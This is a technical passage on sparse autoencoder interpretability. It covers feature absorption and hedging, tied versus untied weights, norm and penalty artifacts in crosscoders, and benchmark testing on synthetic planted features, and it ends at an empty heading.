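Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data. They gave four features random directions at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each, always at strength 1. They then trained an untied SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed pair described above, but this did not affect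 the other two features.

*Broken Latents* reports that tying solved the problem in this setting. The child was present in 20 per cent of the parent's cases, well below the 41 per cent at which the algebra predicts trouble, so the experiment didn't test the harder cases.

The same research group also tested superposition, using ten features in nine dimensions with cosine similarities of about ±0.1 between them. The parent feature was again present 25 per cent of the time and each other feature 5 per cent. The untied SAE showed absorption. The tied SAE recovered all ten directions, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. The rule for orthonormal directions explains this error, because DᵀD isn't the identity when directions overlap, so even the correct vectors give slightly wrong values.

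Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the untied parent latent's value was 1 without the child but only 0.22 with it. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 while the child was present, the parent latent did not fire. In another variation, the parent was absent from 5 per cent of the child's appearances, and the parent latent's value fell to 0.67 when both were present. A researcher who checks only whether a latent fires would miss this last effect, and one who uses its value to measure strength would be misled.

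### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues needed a property with known labels, so they used the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". When they compared linear probes for each letter with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 models, no SAE matched the probes.

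One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector, setting the latent to zero had little effect. This is good evidence that the model represents "starts with S" on this token, and that the SAE had moved that information into the "short" latent.

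They then counted such cases, including a token only if the probe classified it correctly, every main latent for the letter was inactive, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

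The count is probably too low because it leaves out weakened latents and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, often found both patterns, and they made up most of the absorption in some SAEs. Its score therefore measures what fraction of the feature's representation comes from the absorbing latents.

### Tied SAEs with too few latents

Chanin and Till trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found absorption or something like it. Their post gives no absorption rates for these SAEs, so tying may have reduced the problem without removing it. They went back to artificial data to find the cause, which depended on whether the SAE had enough latents.

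Tying worked very well when the SAE had more latents than features. Given eight latents for four independent features, an untied SAE learned a duplicate latent and a latent for two of the features occurring together. The tied SAE learned exactly the four features and left the other latents unused. It also recovered the features when two of them could occur only with a third.

Tying did not keep features separate when an SAE had fewer latents than features and some features occurred together. Chanin and Till used 20 features and five latents. When the features were independent, tied and untied SAEs both recovered the five that contributed most to the reconstruction error. They then chose two of these five and made one of the other 15 features appear whenever either did. In the tied SAE, the latent for each of the two picked up part of this third feature and a negative component of the other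 latent's feature.

These mixed latents were recognisable by their values, which clustered around several levels instead of one, because the latents fired strongly on their main feature and weakly when the extra feature appeared alone. Penalising the weak responses fixed the latents in artificial data, but the method hasn't worked well on a real language model, possibly because the clusters overlap there.

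In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the same problem, which they called hedging, in its simplest form, using an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The latent should represent one feature and ignore the other, but representing both imperfectly gives a smaller squared error than representing one perfectly.

The best direction for a single tied latent without a bias is easy to calculate. If the parent appears alone in 30 per cent of activations and with its child in 10 per cent, reconstruction error is smallest when the latent leans 17 degrees from the parent towards the child. If the parent appears alone in 10 per cent and with its child in 30 per cent, the best angle is 40 degrees, almost halfway. In loss curves for these two cases, Chanin and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum. This makes sense because the child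 never appears without the parent, so a latent that already fires on the parent does not fire more often when it includes the child.

Hedging can also occur between features that aren't nested. If two features tend to occur together, a latent that tracks the first picks up some of the second, unless the L1 penalty is strong enough to prevent it. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative component of the second, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. In both cases, the SAE recovered both features when given a second latent.

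| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Change to the parent's encoder vector | Subtracts the child | Adds part of the child |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Change together |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Effect of tying | Prevents it in the simple cases tested | Little or none |

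The entry for tying under hedging is based on an experiment in *Broken Latents*, where tied and untied SAEs with one latent learned almost the same mixture of a parent feature and its children.

Real SAEs probably always have too few latents. To measure hedging in them, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should shift along the new latent's direction. In one SAE, a new latent for web page style sheets most strongly shifted a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

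In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. These SAEs were untied, but hedging changes the encoder and decoder together, so tied SAEs of the same width should have a similar problem.

Tying could still help indirectly, because the memory it saves leaves room for about twice as many latents, which should reduce hedging. A comparison between tied and untied SAEs with the same number of latents doesn't measure this advantage.

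### What a low cosine means

Bricken and colleagues argued for untying in 2023 because their SAEs had learned encoder vectors that differed from the decoder vectors. When two features had similar decoder vectors, their encoder vectors were further apart, which reduced interference. In a replication described in the commentary printed with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and he took this as evidence against tying.

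Absorption could also explain this figure, because it too makes the encoder and decoder differ. If a parent latent no longer fires on three child features, its encoder is p − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ and its decoder is p, so their cosine is exactly 0.5. A clean detector for one of two features gives the same cosine if the features' directions overlap by 0.87. Chanin and colleagues suggest that asymmetry might help find absorption, but acknowledge that asymmetry may have other causes.

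The weights alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the absorbed SAE's decoder vectors, p and p + c, represented two genuine features with overlapping directions. A clean detector for the first would have to give 1 for p and 0 for p + c, which p − c does. The clean detector for the second would be c. These are exactly the encoder vectors that absorption produces. An untied SAE that has removed interference between "S-word other than short" and "short" is therefore the same SAE as one that has absorbed "starts with S".

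The dispute is therefore about what the network represents. The intervention described above suggests that Gemma represents "starts with S" on the word "short". If so, the latent's failure to activate there is an error. For another pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese, a Spanish latent should not activate on Portuguese text. Nanda's median covers thousands of latents, which could include many cases of both kinds.

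Untying the encoder from the decoder makes SAEs sparser on real activations. Absorption also makes them sparser, so this is an advantage only if the network's own features are that sparse. Properties such as "is a noun" are present on a large share of tokens, so a good detector for them has to fire often.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports more recent encoder-decoder cosines. For Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, the mean is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is well below the Gemma values at every depth. Liu and Deng conclude that the encoder and decoder carry different information. The gap between the two collections has no single obvious cause, because they differ in language model, number of latents, and other respects.

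Liu and Deng also compared encoder vectors with the model's input tokens and decoder vectors with its output tokens. On Llama, many encoder vectors in early layers matched a group of related input tokens, and many decoder vectors in late layers matched a group of output tokens. These matches don't establish that latents need separate vectors for recognising one token and predicting another. Llama uses different matrices for input and output tokens, so the two comparisons could give different results even if each latent's encoder and decoder vectors were identical. The cosines are more direct evidence that the vectors differ, but they don't show why.

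### When to tie

Tying suits data whose features are nearly at right angles to each other and often nested, provided that the SAE has enough latents. A small model trained on a board game might come close to meeting these conditions. Untying suits features whose directions overlap strongly, especially if the features rarely occur together, such as those for closely related languages. When there are far fewer latents than features, the choice matters less than the number of latents.

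A large language model has both kinds of features, so neither choice will be right for all of them. A researcher can use labelled text to check the features that matter. For example, they can fit probes for Spanish and Portuguese and convert them to patterns, with both filters in the calculation, to estimate how much the directions overlap. They can also count labels to see how often the two features occur together.

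For an SAE that is already trained, it also helps to take the dot product of each token's activation with the latent's decoder vector. Tokens where the dot product is high but the latent doesn't activate are candidates for absorption. If a probe finds the feature on those tokens, and removing the feature's direction changes the model's output, the latent is missing real cases. If the probe doesn't find it, the encoder is probably ignoring a neighbouring feature, as it should.

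The choice also depends on which errors matter for the task. Absorption causes false negatives, while overlap in a tied SAE mostly causes false positives. Someone using a latent to monitor a model for deception, one of the uses that worry Chanin and colleagues, may prefer a tied SAE because a person can check the false alarms. For steering, false alarms matter less than whether the decoder vector contains other features. Absorption adds the parent feature to the child's decoder vector, while tying can push the decoder vectors of overlapping features away from their true directions. The better choice for steering therefore depends on whether the feature is a child or merely overlaps with others.

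## Fixing or penalising norms

SAE designers fix the norms (lengths) of some vectors and penalise those of others, mostly to make training work. These constraints can change how strongly a latent responds, whether it fires on weak cases, and which network a feature seems to belong to.

### Why decoder vectors have length 1

If decoder vectors could have any length, training could avoid almost all of the L1 penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) gives this as the reason for fixing their length at 1. The training code rescales each decoder vector to that length after every step.

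A designer can also close the loophole by leaving the lengths free and multiplying each latent's value by its decoder length inside the penalty. With a ReLU, this is equivalent to fixing the lengths at one, because the rescaling identity turns any free-length SAE into a unit-length one without changing the weighted penalty. The unit-length rule therefore excludes no dictionary here, and any distortion comes from the penalty.

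TopK has no sparsity penalty, but if decoder vectors could have any length, a latent with a large activation and a very short decoder vector could be among the k kept while adding almost nothing to the reconstruction.

### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength a, and a latent with the right decoder direction has the value z. Training minimises

(a − z)² + λz

where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

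z = a − λ/2

With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the total loss is lowest at a value of 0.9. The reconstruction is then 10 per cent too small, but the loss is 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the correct value of 1.

The penalty subtracts the same 0.1 at every strength, so weak cases lose the largest proportion of their value. A strength of 5 becomes 4.9, a strength of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything at or below 0.1 becomes zero. Shrinkage therefore narrows the latent's receptive field as well as lowering its values. A ReLU latent can produce this pattern with an encoder bias of −0.1. Without a bias, it has to shrink every value by the same proportion. If strengths of 1 and 3 are equally common, the best values are 0.96 and 2.88, and very weak cases still get values above zero.

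After training, a researcher can fit a multiplier for each latent to correct its typical value, but no multiplier can recover a value that is zero. Sparsity rules that don't depend on the overall scale of the latent values avoid the problem. Examples are TopK and the Hoyer penalty, which stays the same when every latent value doubles.

### When a length is the measurement

Researchers sometimes read a vector's length as a finding. They do this with crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as SAEs that read and reconstruct several sets of activations at once. One use is to compare a base language model with a version fine-tuned for chat. Each latent has one value per token, computed from both models' activations, and two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector has length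 b and the chat model's has length c, the relative length is

½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c))

A value of 0.5 suggests that the two models use the latent equally, and a value of 1 suggests that only the chat model uses it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative length, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, most of which the team could not readily interpret.

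The penalty could produce some of that pattern by itself. It multiplies each latent's value by b + c, so it acts on each length separately. Suppose a feature has activation 1 in both models, with a true length of 0.3 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model. With λ = 0.2, the shrinkage formula gives

chat: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

base: 0.08 − 0.1 is negative, so the best length is 0

The true relative length is 0.87, but the crosscoder's is 1, so a feature that the base model also has, but more weakly, looks as if fine-tuning created it.

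Lindsey and colleagues considered penalising the joint length √(b² + c²) instead, but preferred the sum for finding model-specific features. In this example, the joint penalty would shorten both vectors by the same proportion, to about 0.20 and 0.05, leaving the relative length at 0.87. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread confirms that the sum encourages latents to belong to one model, while the joint length does not produce exclusive latents. The three groups therefore aren't independent evidence that the models' features divide so neatly.

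### Two artifacts in crosscoders

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They call the failure in the calculation above "complete shrinkage", where the base model's activations contain the feature but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by a vector of length 1. A shared latent with value 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with value 1, together incur the same penalty. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent, and a researcher who finds the separate pair will count the chat-only latent as new in the chat model.

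Minder and colleagues used a method they call Latent Scaling to detect both artifacts. They multiplied a supposedly chat-only latent's values by its chat decoder vector, then used least squares to find the multiple of this product that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the base multiple by the chat multiple. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. In the example above, the ratio is 0.08/0.3 ≈ 0.27, even though the crosscoder's base vector has length 0.

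They then repeated the fit on parts of the activations. A high ratio on the reconstruction errors, computed without the latent, points to complete shrinkage, while a high ratio on the reconstructions points to decoupling.

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at a middle layer, using 73,728 latents with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents with a relative length of at least 0.9, the cutoff for "chat-only". Of these, 2,132 had a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs are weaker evidence of decoupling, because in about 60 per cent of them the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Some may reflect a real difference in when the two models use the same concept.

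### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues had introduced for SAEs. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. The crosscoder version ranks each latent by its value times (b + c). It has no penalty that pushes short vectors to zero, and a shared latent uses one of the n × k places, while a decoupled pair would use two.

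The table counts latents that looked specific to the fine-tuned model by relative length. "False" means a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
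| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen-1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to test |

Minder and colleagues report the last two BatchTopK results as false rates of 0 per cent, but a false rate is undefined when no latents are flagged. The cutoff may also have become too strict. In the Gemma chat comparison, 979 BatchTopK latents had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1, yet only 134 BatchTopK latents passed the relative-length test. For BatchTopK, relative length therefore seems to give few false alarms but miss many latents that are mostly specific to the chat model.

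An intervention suggested that relative length is a better guide to the differences between the models in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the output probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative lengths, to match the number of latents from the L1 crosscoder. Near the start of a response, the top half of these latents closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative lengths did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as in BatchTopK.

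With all latents added, both crosscoders closed 78 per cent of the gap. Comparing only these totals would not have shown that the length of an individual latent's vectors was informative in just one of the two tools.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalising lengths, because BatchTopK also makes latents compete and the two crosscoders started training with vectors of different lengths. BatchTopK favours shared latents, because it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that appeared to be chat-only, but it also increased decoupling and produced no more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. Neither crosscoder can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

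Decoder lengths can also mislead when a crosscoder spans the layers of one model. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that decoder lengths in standard crosscoders spread evenly across layers, yet only one or two layers on average drive each latent's value. The lengths show which layers a latent helps to reconstruct, and these can differ from the layers its information comes from.

### Scaling the inputs to unit length

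A researcher can also fix the length of the activations, dividing each by its own length before fitting a probe or an SAE. The activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) then become the same point, and no tool fitted afterwards can distinguish them. (Dividing all activations by one shared constant is much safer, since it only changes the units, although λ has to change with them.)

Scaling each activation separately also makes unrelated features interfere. Suppose French adds (3, 0) to an activation and legal language adds (0, 4). Scaled to length 1, ordinary French text becomes (1, 0) and French legal text becomes (0.6, 0.8). A probe that requires the first entry to exceed 0.8 will miss the French legal text, even though the French feature was equally strong in both texts before scaling.

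The best evidence that networks can store information in magnitudes comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time into a single running vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small networks that marked a token's position by the size of its contribution to that vector instead of the contribution's direction. The paper calls these "onion representations" because recovering the sequence involves peeling off one magnitude after another. Networks with a running vector of 48 or 64 numbers learned only onion representations. Those with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though their representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism.

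Scaling to unit length would hide only part of such a code. In a simplified version, token A adds (4, 0) in first position and (2, 0) in second, while token B adds (0, 4) in first position and (0, 2) in second. The sequences AB and BA give (4, 2) and (2, 4), which remain different after scaling. But A alone gives (4, 0) and AA gives (6, 0), and scaling makes them identical.

Ignoring length can also help. In the six-cluster experiment by Hindupur and colleagues, scaling every point to length 1 would spread tight clusters around a circle, where a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest, including the inner ones.

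For current language models, the evidence mostly suggests that an activation's direction matters more than its length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping lengths. This makes sense because most such models rescale an activation before each layer processes it. An average over random pairs could still hide a few features for which length matters.

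Naihin and Stambler then trained SAEs that could choose how much to use length. Their encoder score, leaving out a bias and an overall scale, was

(length of x)ᵃ × cosine between x and the encoder vector

Setting the exponent a on the activation's length to 1 gives the usual dot product with a unit-length encoder vector, and setting it to 0 ignores the activation's length. When all latents shared one exponent, it settled at about 0.26 in training on Qwen3-8B. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. The exponents started at 0, which may have kept them low. Fixing the exponent at 0 made the SAE collapse, because the decoder still had to reconstruct activations at their full length.

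The best single latent in the new SAE averaged 81 per cent accuracy across eight classification tasks, compared with 67 per cent in an ordinary SAE with the same reconstruction quality. Most of the ordinary SAE's latents had no counterpart in the new one, and 86 per cent of their firings were on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the ordinary SAE never learned many of the content features. But when they kept an SAE's trained weights and swapped the scoring rule, classification accuracy depended on the rule used for reading rather than the one used in training. Some of the missing features may therefore have been in the ordinary SAE's weights but hidden by its scoring rule.

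The ordinary SAE did 3.5 percentage points better on sentiment, where length may carry useful information, so researchers studying sentiment should probably keep the length. It also did as well or better in deep layers of some older models whose rescaling step works differently.

### Cosine similarity and the training penalty

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors it compares, but it can still depend on the training penalty. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender models that learn a vector, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

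Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine is 0. If we multiply every film's first entry by 3 and divide every user's first entry by 3, the predictions don't change, but the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first entries by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the cosine is −0.8.

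Steck and colleagues found that one common penalty depends only on the product of the two embedding matrices, so it is the same for all these versions. In one case they worked out, the cosine between any two different items is zero in an equally good solution. Penalising the two matrices separately gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity.

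*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if training holds the item vectors to length 1. Normalising them after training is too late, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. The advice is good, but the proof is incomplete. If the two films are shortened to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying first entries by 1.22 and second entries by 0.71 keeps both at length 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, and a large and varied catalogue almost certainly would too.

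An SAE's decoder vectors are safer to compare by cosine than these embeddings, because stretching one coordinate would spoil the reconstruction. Rescaling a whole latent changes its decoder vector's length but not its direction. The penalty can still affect decoder cosines indirectly by changing which dictionary training finds.

Comparing tokens by their latent values is riskier because the result depends on how each latent is scaled. If two tokens have the values (1, 1) and (1, 0), their cosine is 0.71. Multiplying the second latent's values by 10 and dividing its decoder vector by 10 lowers the cosine to 0.10 without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the decoder lengths at 1 gives a single answer, but this scale is a convention and doesn't necessarily give the right measure of similarity.

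### Finding the numbers that depend on a fixed length

For a ReLU SAE, a researcher can multiply one latent's encoder vector and bias by 10, divide its decoder vector by 10, and recompute each number they plan to report. Any number that changes depends on the convention for lengths. Latent values and cosines between tokens' latent values change under this test, but the test doesn't detect the crosscoder problem, because dividing both decoder vectors by 10 leaves their relative length unchanged. To find the effects of a penalty, the researcher has to refit without it or retrain with a different one.

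| Reported quantity | What may have set it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A latent's value, or a cutoff on it | Unit decoder length, L1 penalty | Refit the latent's scale by least squares without the penalty |
| How often a latent fires on weak cases | L1 penalty | Retrain with half the penalty |
| Relative decoder length in a crosscoder | Penalty on each length | Apply Latent Scaling to the latents that look specific to one model |
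| Cosine between two tokens' latent values | Unit decoder length | Rescale every latent to the same variance and recompute |
| Cosine between two decoder vectors | Penalty, through the choice of dictionary | Retrain under another sparsity rule |
| Probe accuracy on unit-length activations | Scaling of the inputs | Refit the probe on the original activations |

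## Testing both versions on data with known features

Researchers have no list of the features in a trained language model to check against when a full tool and a simplified one disagree. They can instead build artificial activations from features they choose, so that they know which features each activation contains and can see which version of the tool recovers them.

### Planting features

For each feature, the researcher chooses a direction, how often the feature occurs and how strong it usually is. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Features built into the data this way are called planted features. The researcher can also add a constant vector to every activation to move the data off-centre.

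The full and simplified versions should train on the same activations in the same order. They should also have the same average number of active latents, so that a difference in sparsity isn't mistaken for an effect of the simplification. The researcher then repeats the comparison with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a tool's starting weights. A tied and an untied SAE can share starting weights for each seed if the untied SAE's decoder starts as the transpose of its encoder.

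The derivations in the earlier sections suggest what to plant for each constraint:

| Choice to test | Structure to plant | Predicted failure | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoder bias | An average activation far from zero | Decoder vectors lean towards the average | Average at zero |
| No encoder bias, with ReLU | A concept that counts as present only above some strength | The latent fires on weak cases | The same concept, always strong or absent |
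| Tied weights | Independent features whose directions overlap by 0.6 | The latent fires on the neighbouring feature | Directions at right angles |
| Untied weights | A child feature that occurs only with its parent | The parent latent doesn't fire on the child's cases | Features that occur independently |
| L1 penalty with unit-length decoder vectors | A wide range of strengths | Values are too low and weak cases are missing | One fixed strength |
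| Activations scaled to length 1 | Two concepts with the same direction and different strengths | The tool can't tell them apart | Concepts with different directions |

A test of tying needs data with both nested and overlapping features, because nested features alone are predicted to favour the tied SAE, and overlapping features alone the untied one.

Increasing the planted structure in steps also helps show why the two versions differ. If an SAE without a decoder bias matches the full version when the average activation is zero, but falls further behind as the average moves away from zero, the missing bias is the likely cause. If the simplified SAE is already behind at zero, there is probably another cause, such as a learning rate that suits only the full version.

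### Oracles and degraded controls

A recovery score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect tool and a useless one would score. In the audit of SAEBench, Chanin used an oracle whose decoder vectors were the planted directions and whose encoder returned the planted strengths. The oracle had no constraints, so it was correct by construction. If a trained SAE scores higher than such an oracle on a metric, the metric is flawed.

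For a simplified tool, it would be useful to know more than that, so a researcher can add an oracle that obeys the constraint.

A tied SAE can be set by hand by giving each latent its true direction in both the encoder and decoder, then choosing the best threshold. If the hand-set SAE scores 0.95 and the trained one scores 0.70, the tying constraint allows much better results than training found. If both score 0.70, the constraint is the more likely cause of the low score, although other vectors might still do better.

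Chanin used two kinds of degraded SAE as controls. The first kind had random weights, and one of these had its threshold tuned so that about as many latents fired as in a trained SAE. The second was a trained SAE with its decoder vectors shuffled among the latents. Its latents still fire on the same activations as before the shuffle, but it reconstructs those activations with the wrong directions, so it tests whether a metric depends on the decoder.

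### SynthSAEBench-16k

Many planted-feature experiments use only a few features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 features in 768-dimensional activations. The average cosine between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour's is about 0.15.

Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has a root feature, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can occur only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The most common features fire with a probability of up to 0.4, and the rarest with a probability of about 0.0005. An activation contains 34 features on average.

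The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so running many seeds is practical.

The benchmark has two main recovery scores, called GT-MCC and GT-F1 in Chanin's audit (GT stands for "ground truth"). GT-MCC measures how closely decoder vectors align with the planted directions. It pairs them one to one to maximize total absolute cosine similarity, then reports the average across pairs. GT-F1 compares each latent with its best-matching planted feature and computes the F1 for whether the two are active on the same activations.

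The same latent can have a high cosine and a lower F1, or the reverse. For example, a parent feature's latent may have exactly the right decoder vector but not fire on the 20 per cent of its feature's cases that contain a certain child. Its cosine is 1, but its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is about 0.89. The child's latent fires on exactly the right cases, so its F1 is 1, but its decoder vector mixes parent and child equally, so its cosine with the child's direction is only 0.71.

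Reporting both also matters more generally because a full and a simplified SAE may have different receptive fields even if they learn identical decoder vectors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reach the same reconstruction accuracy while activating different latents on some inputs.

GT-MCC and GT-F1 are not enough to test norm constraints, because GT-MCC doesn't depend on vector length and GT-F1 depends only on whether a latent's value is above zero. If an L1 penalty shrinks a latent's values by a third without reducing any to zero, both scores stay the same. A researcher who wants to measure feature strength should also compare each latent's values with the planted strengths.

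### Rankings, and the missing test of tying and biases

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five SAE designs at several sparsity levels, with five seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, did best on both recovery scores despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly to each other and lower than Matryoshka.

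Linear probes with biases, trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. Flat boundaries can therefore separate these features very well, and the SAEs' lower scores are not due to missing information in the activations.

Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision, so the two versions in a comparison need the same sparsity.

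Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test tying or bias removal separately. The closest case is the Matching Pursuit SAE, which has no biases and no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. This design had the best reconstruction but poor recovery scores. When the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse. These results are a strong reason not to judge a simplified tool by its reconstruction, but they don't show that tying or missing biases caused the poor recovery, because the step-by-step selection could also be responsible.

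The default dataset would be a weak test of these simplifications. Its added constant vector has length 0.5, while the average activation has length 28. The features also shift the average because their strengths are never negative, but the benchmark doesn't vary this shift separately. Hedging probably affects tied and untied SAEs alike when they have only 4,096 latents, and this could obscure the effect of tying. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation explains how to build other datasets with chosen levels of overlap, hierarchy and correlation. A researcher could use the same tools to add a larger constant vector, and train SAEs with at least as many latents as features.

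In one existing variation, which is relevant to norm constraints, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let feature strengths vary more widely. GT-MCC rose and GT-F1 fell for every design, because strong instances of a feature made its direction easier to learn, while weak instances became hard to distinguish from interference. Averaging the two scores could have hidden both changes.

### Whether the benchmarks are precise enough

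After testing on data with planted features, researchers usually turn to benchmarks on real language models, where the differences between two versions may be smaller than the benchmark's noise. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench reran the benchmark's metrics on an unchanged SAE, compared them with the true recovery scores on SynthSAEBench, and checked whether they could distinguish SAEs during training.

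Two of the metrics failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when predicting profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one category more than the classifiers for others. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training made SAEs worse. On planted data, at the metrics' standard settings, SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP had almost no correlation with GT-MCC.

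The most reliable metric was sae-probes. For each of 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, it trains a classifier on a small number of latents, such as the five most informative, and measures the classifier's accuracy. But sae-probes and related metrics can miss latents that fire too often. The classifier learns its own threshold, so the extra firing doesn't lower its accuracy as long as the latent's values are higher when the feature is present. This matters for simplified tools because removing the encoder bias from a ReLU SAE tends to make latents fire too often. On planted data, a similar metric using 16 latents to detect single features had a correlation of 0.49 with GT-MCC but −0.22 with GT-F1.

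Shuffling the decoder of a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, as a control, left the sae-probes score unchanged at 0.881 and the autointerp score unchanged at 0.790. Autointerp measures how well one language model can predict a latent's firing from another model's description of it. These metrics therefore can't detect damage that affects only the decoder. One of the scores in RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity without changing others, did fall, from 0.697 to 0.290.

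Seven of the 34 metrics separated the similar Matryoshka variants described earlier. They include sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents and the RAVEL score above.

### Interpreting a gap of 0.01

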